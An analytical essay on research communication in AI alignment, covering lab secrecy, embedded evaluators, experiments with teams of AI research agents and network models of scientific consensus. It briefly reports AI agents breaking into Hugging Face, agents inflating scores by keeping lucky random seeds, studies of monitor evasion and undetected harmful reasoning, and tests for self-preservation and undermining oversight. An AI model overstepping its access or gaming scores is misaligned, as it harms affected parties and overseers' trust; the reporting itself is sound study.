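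Anthropic's alignment researchers publish a great deal. The Anthropic *Alignment Science Blog* lists 37 items for 2025 and 19 for January to July 2026, including a few announcements. The rate fell only slightly, from a little over three a month to a little under three, so there is no sign of a sharp retreat into secrecy. These counts leave out any work the company chose not to publish, however. Some items are tools that outsiders can use, such as Petri, a program that tests models automatically. Others look like the negative results that companies have little reason to publish, such as a study in which training failed to make models reason about harmful tasks without detection. The blog is also partly meant for notes and early findings that its researchers don't consider worth a full paper.

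Companies give two main reasons for withholding the rest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first danger is real, since a detailed account of how a company's monitoring system fails would also help people evade it. Anthropic does publish some work of this sort, including a study of transcripts that slip past monitors. The commercial reason is just as understandable from the company's side. Google's investors, for example, worried that the company had lost its early lead to OpenAI.

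Neither reason is about keeping researchers' judgement independent. A few researchers have chosen not to disclose their work for that purpose, but companies keep secret what rivals or attackers could use. A company may therefore hide a training trick that others would have benefited from copying, while publishing an influential but mistaken argument about alignment on a public blog.

### Duplicated work and missing negative results

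Suppose ten methods look equally promising, only one works, and a lab needs one round to test a method. Five labs that share their results and divide up the list find the right one in 1.5 rounds on average. If the five labs share nothing and each goes through the list in its own random order, the first to succeed does so after 2.2 rounds on average, and the last after 8.8. If every lab needs the method for its own systems, the time the last lab takes matters most.

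This example assumes that a test always gives the right answer. When tests are noisy, repeating them is useful, and five labs that try the same method amount to a replication study. But the labs benefit from the repetition only if they compare results. Otherwise each runs the full experiment and learns only from its own result.

A lab has even less reason to publish its failures than its successes. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Selective release can also bias the evidence, because readers see only the results a company chose to show them.

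Hiding a failure sometimes helps in Zollman's model, since the ring worked by keeping C's bad result from D. How much it helps depends on how hard the question is. On a hard question, a single discouraging batch is hardly better than a coin toss, so a second lab that never hears of it loses almost no information and may keep working on a good method. If the question is easy, the batch is nearly always right, and the second lab will probably waste effort on a bad method. Companies can't easily sort their failures by difficulty, and nothing in the reported rules suggests that they try.

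### Labs that test each other's models

In early summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house tests on each other's publicly released models, and in August they published the results at the same time. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. The tests used simulated settings, with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off.

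Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often.

This exchange comes closer than anything else the labs have done to the combination that the two-lab example requires. Each company ran its internally developed tests on models that the other had already tested in its own way. A flaw in one company's tests need not appear in the other's, so the exchange can expose systematic errors that more data from the same test would only repeat. But the link covered only released models, and it showed how they behaved, not how the companies had trained them. It was also slow. By the time the results came out, OpenAI (2025) had launched GPT-5, which it described as substantially better in areas including sycophancy.

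The labs also have a standing channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members can exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. A warning about a vulnerability helps members protect themselves, but they don't learn from it whether a rival's approach to alignment works, and researchers outside the group don't receive it. In a report on outside assessments, the Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. A confirmatory assessment can catch carelessness, but an assessor who accepts the developer's framework also accepts any mistake built into it.

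### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary White House accord that includes outside assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

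Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. In October Anthropic gave much wider access to six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. They can use tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and they can publish without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, and evaluators in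 the lowest need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had set out its own principles in September, including time to fix problems before assessors publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, with Apollo Research, which studies scheming, and with the research labs Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these agreements vary a good deal.

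| Evaluator | Size or length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No prior approval, narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, and OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | Its own report, but nothing on internal-only models |

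Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four organisations are good choices but that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

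METR now works inside two labs, but it can't freely tell one what it saw at the other, so anything it passes between them has to go through its published reports. Those reports are about risk. OpenAI's researchers may learn from them that a failure occurred at Anthropic and how METR found it, which would help them look for the same failure in their own models. They are less likely to learn which of several training methods works best, because the companies treat training details as commercial secrets.

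Redactions can also change what kind of information evaluators pass on. Anthropic wants evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", which would let readers judge for themselves. Apollo Research can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, but if OpenAI removes the evidence, readers have only those conclusions and a note that something is missing. Transluce must leave out results on internal-only models and can give the full version only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

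The bridges also carry limited information. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Later assessments have more time, but half a dozen people still can't absorb the work of hundreds.

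If the same few evaluators check every lab, their mistakes will affect all of them. A test that misses a certain kind of deception at one company will probably miss it at the next. The labs would do better with several evaluators who use different methods, so OpenAI's choice of four organisations has an advantage over relying mainly on one. Goodfire will study the insides of OpenAI's models, while Transluce will mostly review OpenAI's existing alignment tests. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers.

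### Confidentiality inside a lab

Labs may also keep projects secret from some of their own staff, in which case a lab is not the complete network assumed in the six-lab example.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Such fear would restrict communication whoever is right about the dismissals.

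OpenAI's terms for assessors also restrict communication. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance, although it can ask to speak to more people. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

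Internal barriers could preserve some diversity, since teams that can't see each other's early results may pursue different approaches for longer. But teams in a company usually report to the same managers, who see everyone's results, so the network is closer to Zollman's wheel than to his ring. It may be even more centralised, because each member of the wheel still decides what to test, whereas a company's leaders can end a research programme for everyone, including people who still believe in it. Leaders can also expand a programme, as in Hendrycks's explanation that interpretability surged because Anthropic's leaders favoured it.

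A large lab may therefore count as one researcher with a great deal of data when it chooses research programmes. The frontier labs would then have only a handful of independent decision-makers between them, which is closer to the small groups in which Zollman found his effect than the field's headcount suggests. Five labs with hundreds of alignment researchers between them could abandon a good programme after only five people, or five small committees, had lost faith in it.

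## What experiments with teams of AI research agents show

Researchers can test how communication affects research by using teams of AI agents, which are language models that plan a task, write and run code, and act on the results. They can start many copies of an agent and choose which copies see each other's work. They can't run the same comparison on the alignment field itself, because they can't rerun its history without the forums. Several groups ran experiments with agent teams in 2026, some of them on alignment problems.

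### Assigning different starting points

One of these problems is weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from the labels. The larger model stands for a future system more capable than the people training it, and the aim is for it to outperform its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

(larger model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (larger model taught with correct labels − weak model).

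Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time. If the larger model is right 75% of the time after learning from it, and 80% after learning from correct labels, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Each agent had its own workspace, but all nine posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code.

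Wen and colleagues compared two such teams. In the directed team, each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives interpretability tools and reweighting the training data as examples. Agents in the undirected team received no suggestions.

The directed team scored 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, with a best score of 0.23. The undirected team scored almost three times as high as the humans, a little under 0.69, so the suggestions raised the score by about 0.3.

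To track the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' distribution over the families,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of agents working in a family. Entropy is zero if all nine agents work in one family and 3.2 bits if each works in a different one. With five agents in one family and two in each of two others, it is 1.4 bits. The undirected agents soon crowded into a few families, while the directed team kept its variety.

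Both teams had the same forum, so this experiment tests assigned diversity, not sparse communication. It also does not show that reading the forum caused the crowding. In development runs, Wen and colleagues asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the pool was already skewed towards self-training. They also tried three ways of sharing findings, and agents did best when they could freely browse a full local copy of everyone's results. This favours more communication, although they did not test it at full scale.

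The comparison used one team per condition. Wen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the entropy by resampling individual agents, but nine agents on one forum influence each other, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked, and some tried many random seeds and kept the best, so the 0.97 result is partly due to selecting lucky seeds.

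The team's best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding problems that it had not been developed on. Another of its methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, since they tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences.

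### Starting from human ideas

A larger experiment found no benefit from assigned ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small open models out of faults such as deception and sycophancy. The agents shared a forum, a ranking of results and a survey of earlier research. Each method's score was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that it closed, combined over several benchmarks.

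The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in technical AI safety. They started 30 runs, each from one of these ideas, and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of runs did about equally well.

All five agents in a guided team had the same idea, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested giving each agent a different one. Working on jailbreaks, they ran three kinds of team seven times each: one with no human idea, one with a single shared idea, and one with five different ideas. The teams with no human idea finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error. Five different ideas made the early methods more varied than a shared idea did, with an entropy of 1.9 bits against 1.5, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is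 close to the 0.44 bits of a set with ten methods from one family and one from another.

The conflict with the weak-to-strong result may come from the kind of direction agents received. Vague suggestions leave an agent room to adapt, whereas the jailbreak agents received detailed proposals that they could drop after a fair try. In the weak-to-strong experiment, too, agents did much worse with specific ideas prepared in advance. But the weak-to-strong result could also be luck, since it comes from two teams and the jailbreak result from 21.

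Agreement may also have done little harm in this setting. Across the ten faults, the breadth of the agents' exploration did not correlate with their scores. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach favoured in the published literature. On two other faults, however, the agents switched to another kind of training once it scored better. A group that can still switch has not settled prematurely in the sense that matters for Zollman's model.

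The researchers also ran teams whose agents could train a method only if an AI judge found it surprising enough. These teams matched or beat the others on the benchmarks. In conversations run by the automated auditor Petri, the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

The closest test of communication was a run in which agents worked on sycophancy without the forum, so they couldn't see each other's results. They closed 17.1% of the distance, compared with 23.3% with the forum. This is only weak evidence that the forum helped, because each figure comes from a single run and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than the gap between them.

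### Communicating teams against independent agents

A team can do better than one agent simply because it makes more attempts. A fair test of communication therefore compares a communicating team with the best result from the same number of agents working alone. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on several tasks.

| Task | Agents per team | Communicating teams | Independent agents |
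|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, games solved | 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3, games solved | 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% |
| Packing shapes for 3 hours, best score | 3 | 0.945 | 0.883 |
| Packing shapes for up to 72 hours, best score | 4 | 0.922 | 0.893 |
| Compressing an image classifier for 96 hours, smallest size | 4 | 1,957 bytes | 3,160 bytes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks solved | 2 | 60.7% | 62.4% |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, whose rules the player must work out. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because newer models solve the games easily. It took 33 independent agents to match a communicating team of five. The gain came from only a few of the 25 games. Agents working alone failed all 64 attempts at one of them, while teams of five solved it 65% of the time. The packing results are the best from 20 teams of three and from 60 agents working alone, so both groups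 had the same total time. The 72-hour comparison is less even, with two teams of four against 12 single agents.

Park and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model. A task needs *m* improvements in a row, and each of *k* agents takes a random time *X*ᵢⱼ to find improvement *j*. Independent agents finish when the quickest of them has completed the whole sequence, while a team moves on as soon as anyone completes a step:

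T(independent) = minᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ, and T(team) = Σⱼ minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ.

Suppose a task has five steps and an agent needs an hour on average for each, with exponentially distributed times. One agent takes five hours on average, the quickest of five independent agents takes about 2.7, and a team of five that shares each completed step takes one. If reading each other's work makes the five agents search like only two, the team needs 2.5 hours and loses most of its advantage over independent agents. If they all search in the same way, the team needs five hours, and they would do better working independently. With only one step, even a team whose members search in different ways has no advantage over independent agents.

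This gain depends on agents being able to tell whether a step is an improvement. The games, the packing task and the compression task all gave agents a score as they worked. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the official check came only at the end, and earlier partial checks could miss serious errors. Communication did not help there, although with so few runs the gap between 60.7% and 62.4% means little. Teams also did worse than independent agents when each agent had a small budget, because coordination used up some of it.

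In Zollman's model, by contrast, shared results do harm because they can be misleading. An improvement that everyone can verify avoids this risk if the check is sound. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that a check can fail badly. A team that optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes) closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second and made the model worse on a third. Communication would spread such a false success as quickly as a real one, and isolated agents using the same benchmark could each find it on their own.

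Park and colleagues' teams also had rules to protect diversity. Each agent had to claim a different approach at the start. It could adopt another agent's approach only when that approach was clearly better, and had to keep a variation of its own afterwards. The results therefore support communication combined with these rules, and nobody knows how well the teams would have done without the rules.

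Their records show how open sharing can save an idea that starts badly. In the best packing run, one agent proposed placing each shape where it touched the most occupied cells. Its program was slow, and the score barely changed for half an hour. Another agent read the description and wrote its own version, which raised the score to nearly 0.87. Further work took it past 0.90. In Zollman's model, a disappointing result only discourages the people who see it, but this agent could also see the reasoning behind the idea.

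Keeping a record of past work can also hold a team back. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a team of four communicating agents whose progress on a programming contest problem had stalled. Another 30 attempts per agent raised the best score by 1.4%. When the researchers instead deleted the agents' memories and all earlier solutions except the best one, the score rose by 9.2%. Agents working separately also gained more with a restart (7.0%) than without one (1.9%). The gains varied widely over the three repetitions, but teams with restarts also came first on all four tasks in the study.

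A restart limits what agents learn from earlier work. As in the Zollman effect, this can help because agents who don't know about earlier failures try more things. But a restart also discards approaches that are behind the current best. In Park and colleagues' compression task, one agent had a 1,993-byte classifier when the team's best was 1,970 bytes. The agent combined parts of both to reach 1,959 bytes, and another agent then reduced this to the final 1,957. If the team had kept only its best solution, it would have lost the parts that came from the larger classifier.

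### Who reads whom

Only one of these studies, *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026), compares a ring with a complete network. Shi, Zhang and colleagues asked teams of five agents to find equations that fit scientific data. Each agent saw the same five rows of data and proposed an equation in each of ten rounds. The main experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 100 problems.

They measured quality as *Q* = −log₁₀(error), apart from a tiny constant that keeps *Q* finite. Always guessing the average would give an error of 1. When *Q* falls by 0.33, the error roughly doubles.

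| Team | Whose answers an agent reads | *Q* compared with independent agents (95% interval) | Median number of distinct equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody's | n/a | 8.5 |
| Ring | The agent before it | −0.33 (−0.49 to −0.18) | 2 |
| Star | The central agent's, or everyone's if it is the centre | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.13) | 5 |
| Complete | All four others' | +0.10 (−0.08 to +0.34) | 7 |

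The ring did worst, whereas it did best in Zollman's simulations. But in this ring the agents took turns, and each read the newest answer from the agent before it, so one proposal could pass through most of the team within a single round. In the complete network, all the agents answered at once, using the previous round's answers. The ring was thus closer to the queue in which people copy one another's choices than to a network that spreads news slowly. Shi and colleagues point out that their design cannot separate the effect of timing from that of the network's shape.

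The agents also shared proposals and reasons but no scores, and they had all seen the same data. The Zollman effect could not appear because no agent had an unlucky result that sparser communication could keep from the others. Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) found a related danger in *The Cost of Consensus*, where simple simulated searchers that merged their beliefs at every step could confidently agree on the wrong place.

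Separate attempts helped more than any pattern of communication. With 50 calls to the model per problem, ten independent agents making five attempts each averaged a *Q* 0.70 higher than one agent making 50, which means an error about five times smaller. A few problems with large gains account for much of that average, and the median gain was only 0.11. The model was also weak at the task. Five independent agents beat guessing the average on only 19 of the 100 problems.

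These results depend on how a team's final answer is chosen. Shi and colleagues considered every equation a team had proposed and picked the one that best fitted the data. When they picked only from the last round, the complete network fell from 0.10 above the independent agents to 0.75 below them. So on some problems, its members had found good equations and abandoned them. A permanent record of abandoned ideas would have preserved these equations without removing any links between agents.

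Researchers can measure how varied ideas are even when the ideas have no score. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, written by groups of agents after a discussion. It measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Groups of agents playing junior researchers of equal rank scored 8.08, and groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88.

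Adding more agents barely increased the total variety of ideas. The total Vendi score rose only from about 3.1 with three agents to 3.3 with seven, while the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Groups whose members wrote down ideas separately before talking began with the most variety, and groups divided into subgroups kept criticising each other's ideas for the longest. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experiment shows that some forms of discussion narrow a group's ideas, but it doesn't show that the group then misses the best one.

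### What carries over to people

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *k* agents have a correlation ρ with each other, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging those of

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

fully independent agents. With nine agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.8. However many copies a company runs, it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this example. Cutting the links between copies cannot remove errors that they share from the start. Separating people with different educations and interests could produce more independence than separating copies of Claude did.

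Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute their agents' agreement on methods to the dominant literature, which also influences human researchers. Chen, Tong and colleagues also tested groups that mixed models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the group structures ranked in much the same order. The narrowing therefore does not come only from using copies of one model, though models from different companies may still resemble each other more than people do.

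Agents also change their minds more easily than people. An agent can drop a method after half an hour of training and return to it the next day, whereas a researcher who abandons a programme may lose funding and colleagues. Premature agreement therefore probably does more lasting harm among people. But people also have reasons that agents lack, such as pride or reputation, to persist with an unpopular approach.

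The largest difference between these experiments and alignment research is in the tasks. Communication helped agents most clearly when they had a reliable score and time for several rounds of improvement. Alignment researchers have similar conditions when they try to reduce a measured failure, but not when they choose between research programmes, where Zollman's model fits best. None of these experiments shows how a team behaves when its evidence is noisy and an approach yields no more evidence after the team abandons it.

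Researchers could test this with teams of agents that choose repeatedly between two training methods of nearly equal quality, scoring each trial on only a few test examples. In some teams, agents would share results only with their neighbors in a ring, and in others with the whole team. Both kinds of team would share with the same timing and have no rules about diversity. Detecting a difference between 80% and 90% success would take about 200 teams of each kind. With five agents per team working for 48 hours, at the $4 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner report for running the model, that would cost about $384,000, excluding training.

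## Speed against accuracy when time is short

Even where sparse communication makes a field more accurate, the gain has to be worth the delay. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated agents who worked on a complex problem and copied others who were doing better. Networks that spread information quickly did better than slower ones in the short run and worse in the long run, so the better choice depends on how soon a solution is needed.

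### What the last percentage point costs

In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations with 100 researchers, the complete network took 20 rounds on average to settle and succeeded 99.12% of the time. The ring never failed, but it took 1,977 rounds on average. If a round lasts a week, that is 20 weeks against 38 years. The 100 researchers on the ring would put in about 3,800 years of combined work instead of 38 to avoid a mistake that the complete network makes about once in 114 questions.

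The ring is slow mainly because each researcher sees so little evidence. With Zollman's values, an average batch of 1,000 trials adds only 0.008 to the natural logarithm of a researcher's odds that the new method is better. A run succeeds once everybody's belief in the new method has passed 0.9999, and the most sceptical of 100 researchers usually starts at about 0.01. Convincing that person takes about 1,725 average batches. In the complete network, up to 100 batches arrive each round, so this would take about 17 rounds, close to the simulated 20. On the ring, at most three arrive each round, so it would take 575. The simulated ring takes 1,977 rounds, presumably because some neighbours still prefer the old method and so produce no evidence about the new one.

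### Adding a deadline

Suppose there is a constant chance *h* in each round that the deadline falls, after which the answer is useless. A network that is right with probability *p* and takes *T* rounds then gives the right answer in time with probability of about *p*(1 − *h*)^*T*. The slower network does better only if

*h* < ln(*p*(slow)/*p*(fast)) / (*T*(slow) − *T*(fast)).

For the two networks of 100, this is ln(1/0.9912)/1,957, or about 4.5 in a million per round, which is roughly 0.02% a year with weekly rounds. Someone should therefore prefer the ring only if they are more than 99% sure that the question can wait 38 years.

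The yearly figure depends on how long a round lasts.

| One round lasts | Complete network | Ring | The ring does better if the yearly chance of the deadline is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 20 hours | 82 days | 4% |
| A day | 20 days | 5.4 years | 0.16% |
| A week | 20 weeks | 38 years | 0.02% |
| Six months | 10 years | 990 years | 0.0009% |

Teams of AI agents can finish some experiments within an hour, so even a ring of 100 might settle a question in a few months. But the questions they can test that quickly are mostly about measured failures. Choices between research programmes fit the hard regime better, but a round of those can last months or years.

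The last row probably overstates the time programmes would need, because a round of real projects may be more informative than one of Zollman's batches. If a better programme succeeds 60% of the time and each researcher completes three projects in a round, a round carries about 30 times as much evidence. The ring might then need 60 or 70 rounds instead of 1,977, which would still take more than 30 years at six months each.

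A sparse network is more likely to beat a complete one in a small group, because small complete networks fail more often than large ones. Suppose that the fastest network of six is right 80% of the time after 200 rounds and the most accurate is right 90% of the time after 1,400. These figures are roughly the ends of the ranges that Zollman found, so they exaggerate the difference between any two of his networks. The slower network does better if *h* is below about one in 10,000 per round, or 0.5% a year with weekly rounds. If the gain in accuracy is only five points, from 83% to 88%, the limit falls to about 0.25% a year.

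These sums are approximate. They use the average finishing time rather than the full distribution, which matters little when *h* is this small. Zollman's times include only successful runs. Both studies also measure the time until the last researcher is almost certain, although a company could act much sooner on the majority's opinion. Measuring to the last researcher probably overstates the ring's delay more than the complete network's, since on a ring the last researcher may be 50 links from the first.

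Both studies omit the case where the new method is worse, which favours the ring because a sparse network can be more accurate only when the new method is better. If the two cases are equally likely, the ring's average gain in accuracy is half as large, and the limits on *h* fall by roughly half.

### Networks between the two extremes

The ring is an extreme case because, in a group of 100, it has only 2% of the possible links. Most of the protection may survive a large increase in links, for example if each researcher in the circle were linked to the nearest ten or twenty others instead of the nearest two.

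| Links per researcher | Batches seen per round, at most | Rounds of evidence to convince the biggest sceptic | Neighbourhoods that don't overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 3 | 575 | 33 |
| 10 | 11 | 157 | 9 |
| 20 | 21 | 82 | 4 |
| 99 (complete) | 100 | 17 | 1 |

If each separate neighbourhood has a one in three chance of never giving up on a good method, as in the example of the six labs, the chance that nine of them all give up is less than 3%. Adding another 24 reduces that chance to almost nothing, but the most sceptical researcher then needs more than three times as long to be sure. A community short of time would therefore choose a network much denser than the ring.

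Simulations also support intermediate networks. *The Impact of Network Connectivity on Collective Learning* (2021) models 100 agents who each have the same number of neighbours. When the evidence was always accurate, agents in every network found the truth. When 20% to 40% of it was false, less connected networks made smaller errors. This benefit appeared when evidence arrived often, whereas Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse links help most when data are scarce. The two models work differently, so the result supports having fewer links in general but doesn't confirm Zollman's explanation.

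*Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023) models a world in which the best action changes. If everyone is taking the current best action, they are slow to notice when it stops being the best. Agents share information quickly over strong links and slowly over weak ones. Long-run average payoffs are highest in networks with one large, strongly connected group and enough smaller communities that make different choices and have only weak links to it.

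A model in which the question changes may suit alignment better than Zollman's fixed question does, because AI systems keep changing. Most of the field could share results quickly while a few groups communicated less. But a long-run average leaves time to recover from mistakes repeatedly, and a community with a deadline may not have time to recover even once.

### Mistakes that people can undo

A group that quickly agrees on a wrong answer can lose the time it saved. Suppose somebody always exposes a wrong consensus after *D* rounds and the group then starts again. With the figures for six researchers, and assuming that failed runs take as long as successful ones, the expected time to a right answer is (200 + 0.2*D*)/0.8 rounds for the fast network and (1,400 + 0.1*D*)/0.9 for the slow one. The fast network's expected time is longer only if *D* is more than about 9,400 rounds, or 47 times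 the 200 rounds it takes to reach an answer.

Wasted time alone is a weak argument for sparse networks. The case for them is stronger if a wrong consensus also does lasting damage, for example if a programme's few specialists leave and nobody can restart it. In Zollman's model, nobody ever discovers the mistake.

A fast group also leaves time to check its result. Suppose a complete network of 100 researchers works on a question for 20 weeks, and then a second such network, with its own starting beliefs and no knowledge of the first group's results, works on it for another 20. The two groups would both wrongly abandon the better method on about one question in 13,000. If either group becomes convinced of the new method, people can trust that result, because in this model a group almost never becomes certain of a worse method. Two dense groups in succession would therefore be about as reliable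 as the ring in a fiftieth of the time, but they need twice as many researchers, and the second group must not know the first group's results.

Wu and O'Connor warn that arrangements which preserve diversity, such as sparse networks, can do harm when a community is slow to agree on a successful theory. If a safety technique works, systems will be worse for as long as half the field ignores it. Zollman adds in his 2025 survey that some of these arrangements are particularly likely to split a community into opposing camps, which might never agree.

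### Mistakes that people cannot undo

In alignment, a wrong answer may be worse than a late one, although the calculation so far treats them as equally bad. A company that releases a dangerous system because its researchers agree that it is safe may be unable to reverse the decision. It might have waited if they had still been arguing.

To include this, let a right answer in time be worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A network's expected value is then (*p* − *L*(1 − *p*))(1 − *h*)^*T*. The sparse network is better when the yearly chance of a deadline is below the value in the table, which assumes weekly rounds and the same figures as before.

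| How bad a wrong answer is | 100 researchers | 6 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than no answer (*L* = 0) | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| As bad as a right answer is good (*L* = 1) | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| Three times as bad | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.3% | Neither network's answer is worth acting on |
| A hundred times as bad | 6% | Neither network's answer is worth acting on |

Irreversible mistakes therefore make the case for sparse networks much stronger. But the ring's 100% comes from a finite number of simulations, so it can't rule out an occasional failure. If a mistake would be serious enough, it is unwise for a group of six to rely on either network, and sensible to get more evidence or not release the system.

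The argument also depends on whether companies delay a release while a question is open. If a company releases its system at the deadline whether or not researchers have agreed, a late answer does the same harm as a wrong one, and the limits go back to those in the first row. Caution about wrong answers therefore favours a slow network only where doubt delays a release.

"Confident error" is also a slightly misleading name for what happens in Zollman's model, because some of the people who give up are barely persuaded. In his four-researcher example, D stopped at a probability of 0.463. An outsider who saw only that all four had dropped the treatment might think they were sure. By asking each for a probability, the outsider would learn that at least one was close to undecided, and could pay for another test. If decision-makers ask for these probabilities, a dense network becomes less dangerous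 without becoming any slower.

### How long the field may have

Forecasters disagree widely about the deadline. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. His colleague Eli moved his forecast by a similar amount. In the second-quarter update, the group said its timelines had shortened slightly again and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

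The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The panel's definition is demanding because the system must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

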